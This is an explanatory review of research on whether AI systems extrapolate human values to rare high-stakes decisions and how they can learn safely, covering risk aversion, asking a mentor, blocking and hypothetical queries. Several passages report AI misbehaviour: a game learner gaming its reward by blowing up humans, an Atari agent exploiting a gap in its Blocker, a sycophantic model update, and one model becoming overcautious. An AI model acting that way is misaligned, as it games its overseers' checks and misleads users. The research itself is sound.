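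Abdel Haq and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge with 28 life stories, each describing a person's work, family, friendships and death. They randomly varied the person's income, year of death and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. Some versions also mentioned hardship at work or good health before the final illness. Participants read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Over two rounds, 3,050 Americans made 31,272 choices.

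The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which answered either immediately or after reasoning. The human results were still unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them from its training text.

| Measure | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Approximate rate of agreement with that person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
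| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Pairs where the model correctly infers the majority's preference | – | 86% | 92% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. This is partly because people answer inconsistently. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only about 74% of the time. The last row comes from a statistical model that separates this noise from real differences in preference. After removing the noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, 80% of people prefer the same life in a given pair. The 86% and 92% figures have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true rates could be well below these estimates or close to 100%.

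For rare events, the model also has to estimate accurately how much people value things. Its immediate answers implied a value of extra years of life, relative to income, about 45% higher than people's own choices did, though this difference could be due to chance. When the model reasoned first, the implied value was more than twice as high as people's, and this difference was statistically significant. So reasoning seemed to help it predict which life people would choose, but not how they would trade money against time. Including a participant's background and attitudes in the prompt didn't noticeably help either.

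The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would, and nothing depended on its answer, so the study tests what the model knows but not how it would act. The stories also describe fairly ordinary lives, so they provide little evidence of whether the model knows what people would want in an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Why knowledge may not govern behaviour

The pessimistic answer is that a model can know what people value without acting on it. Ideally, training would tie the model's behaviour to its concept of human values, but it may instead produce a large collection of habits that suit the training tasks. The training signal for that link comes from low-stakes cases, so a model that has learned to consult its knowledge of human values when planning a holiday might not do so when deciding the fate of a country.

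The original problem therefore remains, but in a milder form. One general habit, such as doing what people would want, may carry over to high-stakes cases more easily than thousands of specific ones, but training isn't guaranteed to produce it.

Two experiments suggest that there is a gap between what a model knows and how it behaves, although neither varied the stakes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studies languages with little training data, where safeguards work less well. The internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in widely used languages also separates them in these languages, but at a different threshold. A classifier built on this signal improved when the researchers added examples from the language with less data. If high stakes cause a similar shift, a few high-stakes examples might correct it, but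 developers lack such examples.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitated a careful teacher with agents that imitated a teacher who ignored safety. The settings included a simulated drone and a language model handling customer records. Both kinds learned the training tasks about equally easily, but careful behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks.

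### Training on small gambles

The most direct tests of generalisation from low to high stakes come from a proposal to make AI systems risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training systems so that each extra unit of money, computing power or other resources matters less to them than the last. A system with harmful aims might then accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on seizing power. But in practice, developers can train it only on small gambles.

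The experiments use the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is the change in the system's resources in dollars. A sure $40 has a utility of −0.67, while an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of −0.68, so the system should take the $40. If the sure amount were only $5, it should take the gamble.

For gains, this utility always lies between −1 and 0, so the system never has to predict a huge positive value. A 50% chance of winning any prize, however large, is worth at most a guaranteed $69. But losing $500 has a utility of −148, and losing $5,000 has a utility of about −5 × 10²¹.

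In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical.

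| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity | 39% |

These results are much better than 2%, but only the 70% is clearly better than random guessing. Each question has two to five options, one of them safe, so guessing would succeed between 20% and 50% of the time. A separate reward model ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion doesn't yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

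The range of 98 orders of magnitude also makes the task sound harder than it is. One test question offers a choice between these gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The second option has a far higher average payoff, about $679,000 compared with $14,000. But at these stakes any gain has practically no utility, so the right choice is the option with the smaller chance of the loss. Comparing 14% with 22% is no harder when the prizes are larger.

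### Training a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as a general trait. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model that could see the description then taught a copy that couldn't. The training situations were open-ended, while the tests were multiple-choice.

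On the main tests, character training did about as well as training on the test format itself. Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by making the model act through a software tool. With these changes, the best character-trained version of each Qwen model made the right choice 90 to 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for the versions trained on the original format. On both Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Picking the best of 12 versions makes character training look better than it would on average.

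This is weaker evidence about stakes than about format, because the training situations already included a range of stakes. Describing the kind of agent the model is worked better than giving it procedures to follow, which somewhat supports teaching general traits instead of special cases. But all four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, an unwelcome side effect in a system meant to protect people's long-term interests. One of them was too cautious on every question designed to test the right degree of risk aversion.

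In the forum discussion *Risk Averse AIs*, one of the proposal's authors says they aren't confident that risk aversion will generalise far beyond training in a badly misaligned system, and that it seems hard to be confident of this for any safety property. They think such generalisation is likely enough to make risk aversion worth pursuing as one line of defence.

### What happens when only the stakes change

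Other experiments vary only the stakes of a decision given to existing models. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, one 50% above the average and one 50% below it, and found the guaranteed amount that each model considered equally good. The table gives approximate results.

| Model | Gamble worth $10 on average | Gamble worth $10 million on average |
|---|---|---|
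| GPT-5.6 Sol | $10 | $9.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $9.50 | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $9 | $7.6 million |
| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of $10 | within 4% of $10 million |

The four leading models become more cautious as the stakes rise, so a test with $10 would not predict their behaviour with $10 million. Someone who assumed that Opus 5 would give up 5% of the average payoff for certainty at every scale would be wrong by about $1 million on the larger gamble. The increased caution isn't necessarily a fault, since people also tend to become more cautious at higher stakes, and many would want an adviser to do the same. The gambles were hypothetical and had even odds, so they don't show how models treat a very small chance of disaster.

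Models behaved more predictably when a scenario spelled out a serious consequence, such as a bridge closure or a bank seizure. Rewording these scenarios hardly changed the models' choices, but it had a much larger effect when the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a clear threshold leads a model to adopt one rule and stick to it, while a vague scenario leaves it to decide each time which rule applies.

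Higher stakes can also improve behaviour. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) gave 12 models low-stakes and high-stakes versions of professional dilemmas, with the same professional duty in both. The models acted appropriately 93.7% of the time in the high-stakes versions and 83.4% of the time in the low-stakes ones.

The average hides large differences in both directions. In medical scenarios about honesty, Llama 3.1 70B behaved appropriately 100% of the time at high stakes but only 8.8% at low stakes. In medical scenarios about confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30% at high stakes. Both results fit a tendency to disclose more when a situation seems serious, which is appropriate when a patient is owed the truth but not when the information is confidential. A developer who tested Gemma's confidentiality only at low stakes would have greatly overestimated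 it at high stakes. AI judges scored the answers, and no doctors or other professionals checked the scenarios, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

A model's behavior can change for reasons unrelated to how serious a decision is. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number changed one model's rate of cooperation by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the rescaling had no consequences for anyone. Five models moved in different and often opposite directions, and much of the change occurred when the payoffs were small. In experiments with people, even large changes in real money usually have modest effects.

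### Inferring values from other values

A system might avoid extrapolating from low-stakes cases if it could work out why people value things. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that most people have never had a chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. But anyone can predict that a stranger wouldn't want one, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone values, such as health. The same reasoning works for disasters that have never happened.

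De Font-Reaulx expresses the idea as a formula. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The sum covers every outcome x that o makes more or less likely. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 units to someone, and a vaccine raises their chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%. Being vaccinated is then worth 100 × 0.06 = 6 units, assuming it has no value for its own sake. It is worth nothing to someone already immune. A learner that only saw people getting vaccinated might treat vaccination as rewarding in itself and recommend it to the immune person too.

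The formula can produce values far larger than any in the training data. Suppose the health assistant learns from ordinary choices that a user values a year of life at 2,500 units, and from medical records that a missed heart attack shortens life by an average of 20 years. It can multiply the two to estimate the loss from a missed heart attack at 50,000 units, without having seen the user react to one.

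Errors in the inputs carry over to the result. If the assistant overvalued years of life as much as GPT-5.4 did after reasoning, it would put the loss at about 114,000 units and call an ambulance once the risk reached roughly 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 500. It would call some ambulances needlessly, but that is a much smaller mistake than waiting until the risk reached 1 in 10.

The proposal also can't identify something a person values for its own sake but has never shown any sign of valuing. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless. The proposal assumes that the system's goal is to maximise the values it infers. It could therefore help a system know what matters in an emergency, but making the system act on that knowledge is a separate problem.

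### Detecting a wrong extrapolation

Another approach, value extrapolation, aims to extend people's values sensibly to new situations and to detect when an extension has gone wrong. A simple video game illustrates how this could work. The player has to get small human figures safely off the right side of the screen by drilling through obstacles. A yellow bar grows whenever a human escapes. The player can also clear obstacles by blowing up a human, but then a large yellow frowning face appears.

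A learner trained on recordings of good play mostly associated reward with the growing yellow bar. The frowning face covered the same part of the screen in yellow and scored even higher, so the learner blew up every human it could. The following check exposed the mistake:

1. Collect the highest-scoring moments from the training recordings.
2. Collect the highest-scoring moments from the agent's own play.
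3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

The classifier separated them almost immediately, a sign that the agent was earning its reward in a new way. The agent could then have asked a person for help. Instead, it treated its new high-scoring moments as worthless and learned a second reward function, which led it to save nearly all the humans. It did equally well when it hedged by maximising the lower of the two rewards.

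A later rerun showed that even after the correction, the second reward function still responded to the yellow bar and not to the escaping humans. It improved only after the learner received extra pictures in which a human escaped but the bar didn't move, though as few as 40 were enough.

A classifier that checks for unfamiliar situations would also flag many real emergencies, because they look different from everyday training data. It can detect that a situation is new, but not whether the system's values still apply there.

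People themselves may not know what they would want in a high-stakes case. In everyday cases, their choices, statements and later regrets mostly agree, so a learner can use any of them. Suppose a new treatment doubles a person's lifespan but erases most of their memories. The person might reject it while healthy, accept it when dying, and feel no regret afterwards because they can't remember what they lost. To extrapolate this person's values, someone has to decide which of those reactions counts, and no amount of everyday feedback would settle that.

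## How can an AI learn when a single mistake cannot be undone?

A system that extrapolates people's values wrongly can often learn from the mistake, but some mistakes can't be corrected. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives examples from AI agents that use software tools: a deleted record, a sent message or a completed payment. A chatbot can take back a factual error, but an agent's irreversible step limits what it can do afterwards. Most learning theory assumes such mistakes don't happen. Researchers have tried letting the learner ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations, having a person block dangerous actions, and asking people about dangerous situations before the system encounters any.

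### Why ordinary guarantees fail

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, defined here as the total reward of a good reference policy minus the learner's own total. Under a standard guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. For example, regret might be 1,000 units after a million rounds and 10,000 after 100 million. The average has fallen tenfold, but the total has risen tenfold. A growing total is acceptable if each unit represents a slow answer, but not if it represents a fatal crash.

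Learners typically achieve such guarantees by trying every action and seeing what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by choosing one, and then it can't go back.

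Many proofs avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that someone periodically resets the learner, or that it can always return to an earlier situation. Others measure regret only from the situation the learner has already reached. By that standard, a learner permanently trapped in a bad situation has no regret, because no action available there would do better.

### Low-stakes settings

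In the forum post *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano describes when ordinary learning is good enough. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes developers to collect new data and retrain the system. If circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much. OpenAI made roughly this kind of correction when it began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it.

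Christiano's formal goal is that after T decisions, the system's total value should fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than a multiple of

ρk√T

where ρ (rho) is the largest difference that one decision can make and k is the number of decisions before retraining catches up. The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. But if ρ rises from 1 unit to 50,000, reaching the same average takes 50,000², or 2.5 billion, times as many decisions. Christiano expects neural networks to come close to such a bound but can't prove it. The argument also assumes a good reward, which is hard to provide when the effects of a decision take years to appear.

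Whether the health assistant is in a low-stakes setting depends on whether we take the developer's or the patient's point of view. If the assistant holds 10 million conversations a week and is retrained weekly, it will handle about 1,000 critical cases before each retraining. The developer can learn from those cases and improve the assistant the next week, but a patient whose heart attack it missed may have died by then.

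In high-stakes settings, developers can't wait for a difficult decision to arise and then train on it, because the system has to get it right the first time. Christiano therefore treats "handling catastrophes" as a separate, harder-to-define part of the alignment problem. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

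### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a model for decisions that could be catastrophic. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff, μ (mu), is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product

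μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. If every payoff is 0.999, the average looks excellent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 37%. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers.

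The learner can use those answers elsewhere only if similar situations call for similar actions. The model assumes "local generalisation", meaning that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the current one changes the chance of catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, in the worst case a learner either keeps asking the mentor at a rate that never falls to zero or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

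A numerical version of the proof shows why. Suppose every situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A coin toss determines which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Half of its guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

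### Acting in familiar cases and asking in unfamiliar ones

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking the mentor can both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The coin-toss example doesn't meet this condition because it allows any pattern of safe actions, however irregular.

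One standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which its policies can assign every possible combination of two actions. For example, rules of the form "refer every spot on an X-ray above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule refers a small spot and dismisses a larger one. For classes with finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that situations aren't concentrated too narrowly. This condition isn't needed under a stricter measure of complexity.

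The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, which occasionally asks the mentor at random, proposes an action.
2. The learner finds the most similar stored case in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that case is close enough, within a distance ε (epsilon), the learner takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the case.

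Suppose an AI system reads X-rays and decides whether to dismiss a spot or refer the patient to a specialist. The distance between two cases is the difference in spot size, ε is 0.2 mm, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. The mentor has dismissed a 3 mm spot and referred a patient with an 8 mm spot.

- For a spot of 3.1 mm, the algorithm proposes dismissal. The 3 mm case is only 0.1 mm away, so the system dismisses the spot. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk compared with the mentor's own choice.
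- For a spot of 5 mm, it proposes dismissal again, but the nearest dismissed case is 2 mm away. The system asks, and the mentor refers the patient.
- For a spot of 5.1 mm, a proposal to refer goes ahead, because the mentor referred a similar case. A proposal to dismiss would lead to another question.

The ordinary algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the extra risk from each one to L × ε. With five mistakes, the total extra risk is at most 5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1%. Halving ε halves this risk limit but requires more questions. For spots of up to 30 mm, the distance check requires at most about 150 questions per action, plus one for each wrong proposal it catches. If density also mattered and covered a similar range, the maximum would rise to tens of thousands of questions.

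### Adding rewards and irreversible changes

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends it to learners that must also earn reward, in environments where each action affects what happens next and some changes are permanent. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently. The learner therefore has large regret if the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell.

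Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the learner does reach. An algorithm with the earlier guarantee against catastrophe keeps both losses small without modification.

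The result shows what is possible in principle, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on the rate of asking falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, lowering the limit to 1% takes 100 million rounds when n is 1 and 10^44 when n is 10. They expect that starting with recorded data could improve this significantly.

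### Is the mentor available and right?

The theorems guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor. If doctors overlook a rare condition, the learner may overlook it too. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system. This condition is hard to meet for rare events. Even clinicians often disagreed about how ChatGPT should respond to possible mental health emergencies.

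The mentor must also answer before the learner acts. In December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis were delayed waiting for answers during a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw this as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

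Rare events often affect many users at once, so the average number of questions is a poor guide to how many mentors a system needs. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two operators can keep up, but if a power cut makes every car ask a question every ten minutes, the company needs 100. Waymo responded to this problem by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the demand for help but relies more on the cars' judgement.

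A safe default can help when nobody answers. The health assistant could tell a user with possible heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance, since a needless ambulance does far less harm than a missed heart attack. Stopping is a less reliable default for a car, because a stationary car can block an emergency vehicle.

### Can a system tell what is unfamiliar?

The ask-for-help algorithm needs an accurate measure of how similar two cases are, though not a full description of what makes them alike. Plaut and colleagues consider what would happen if the risk of cancer jumped sharply for spots larger than 3 mm. A measure based only on size would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly identical, even though their risks would be very different. A health assistant faces the same difficulty with words. "Heartburn since dinner" and "heartburn since dinner, and my left arm aches" look similar but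 call for different advice.

Current methods for deciding when to ask for help are unreliable. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. At each step, an agent either acted or took a penalty to hand control to an expert. The agent had mastered its training tasks, but it now faced unfamiliar ones and had never worked with the expert.

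No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's confidence significantly outperformed a dedicated detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments. A method that could practise on the test tasks with the expert did substantially better in 10 environments, which suggests much room for improvement.

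The success of random asking probably doesn't extend to rare disasters, because the comparison measured average reward. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 90% chance of missing a single decisive moment. Asking too often is also a problem, because critical cases are so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce far more unnecessary questions than useful ones.

### Blocking dangerous actions during training

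An older approach leaves it to a person to notice the danger. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on three Atari games in which they had declared certain outcomes catastrophic:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. They blocked each catastrophic action, and the agent received a penalty for attempting it.
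2. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent continued training at full speed.

The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An early version of the Blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat an easy level and score more points, and after 16 million frames it learned that the Blocker didn't stop it from dying in the top right corner of the screen. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

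A Pong agent that received large penalties for catastrophes, but was free to cause them, never stopped causing them. It apparently kept forgetting how bad they were and had to relearn this.

The main obstacle was human labour, which Saunders and colleagues estimated with a simple formula:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per attempted catastrophe, collecting 120 examples takes a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

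By the same formula, finding 120 critical conversations with the health assistant means reading 1.2 million. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The method also works only for dangers that a person can recognise and prevent at the last moment, and in many medical cases the decisive error comes much earlier.

Later work on robots has used human interventions more efficiently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that asks for help based on novelty and risk, and another that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction needn't be nearly perfect. Most such systems still need an operator to keep watching. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person available as a backup.

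### Asking about hypothetical cases first

People can also judge dangerous behaviour before it happens. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST:

1. Train a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions.
2. Use it to invent sequences of behaviour that are especially informative. They may be ones on which several reward models disagree, ones with very high or very low predicted reward, or ones unlike any seen before.
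3. Ask the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward models and repeat until the user is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned models.

Sequences with a very high predicted reward can reveal mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit. Sequences on which the models' predictions differ can help distinguish between values that lead to the same everyday choices. For example, suppose a runaway train is heading for one person, and diverting it would kill several. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to cause a death would both leave it alone. If the train were heading for several people and diverting it would kill one, only the person who wants to minimise deaths would divert it.

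In a simple navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained on real behaviour failed 75% of the time, largely because the task was designed so that they seldom encountered unsafe states during training.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional world as safely as they could and 10 hours rating hypothetical behaviour. The agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge, and it collected two on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were the contractors' own mistakes.

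More recent methods need less human time or collect more detailed answers. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people played a racing game inside a learned simulator for a few minutes, then compared clips and said whether safety was the reason for their choice. Training gave more weight to choices based on safety. This could make the agent safer, though it sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) learns signs of danger for robots from imagined behaviour and reports good results on physical robots.

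Hypothetical questions don't require an expert on call, and developers can ask about rare cases as often as common ones. However, the learned simulator must be able to produce the danger, and people can misjudge described or simulated events. Reddy and colleagues also found a trade-off between realistic and informative questions. Realistic sequences worked best in a racing game, but the navigation task required unrealistic ones because realistic behaviour never reached the trap.

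Asking in advance could also make it easier to provide a mentor after release. Suppose the health assistant faces 1,000 emergencies a week, and doctors have already labeled a large set of invented ones. If 95% of the real emergencies are similar enough to the invented ones for the assistant to handle alone, only 50 a week need an urgent answer from a doctor.
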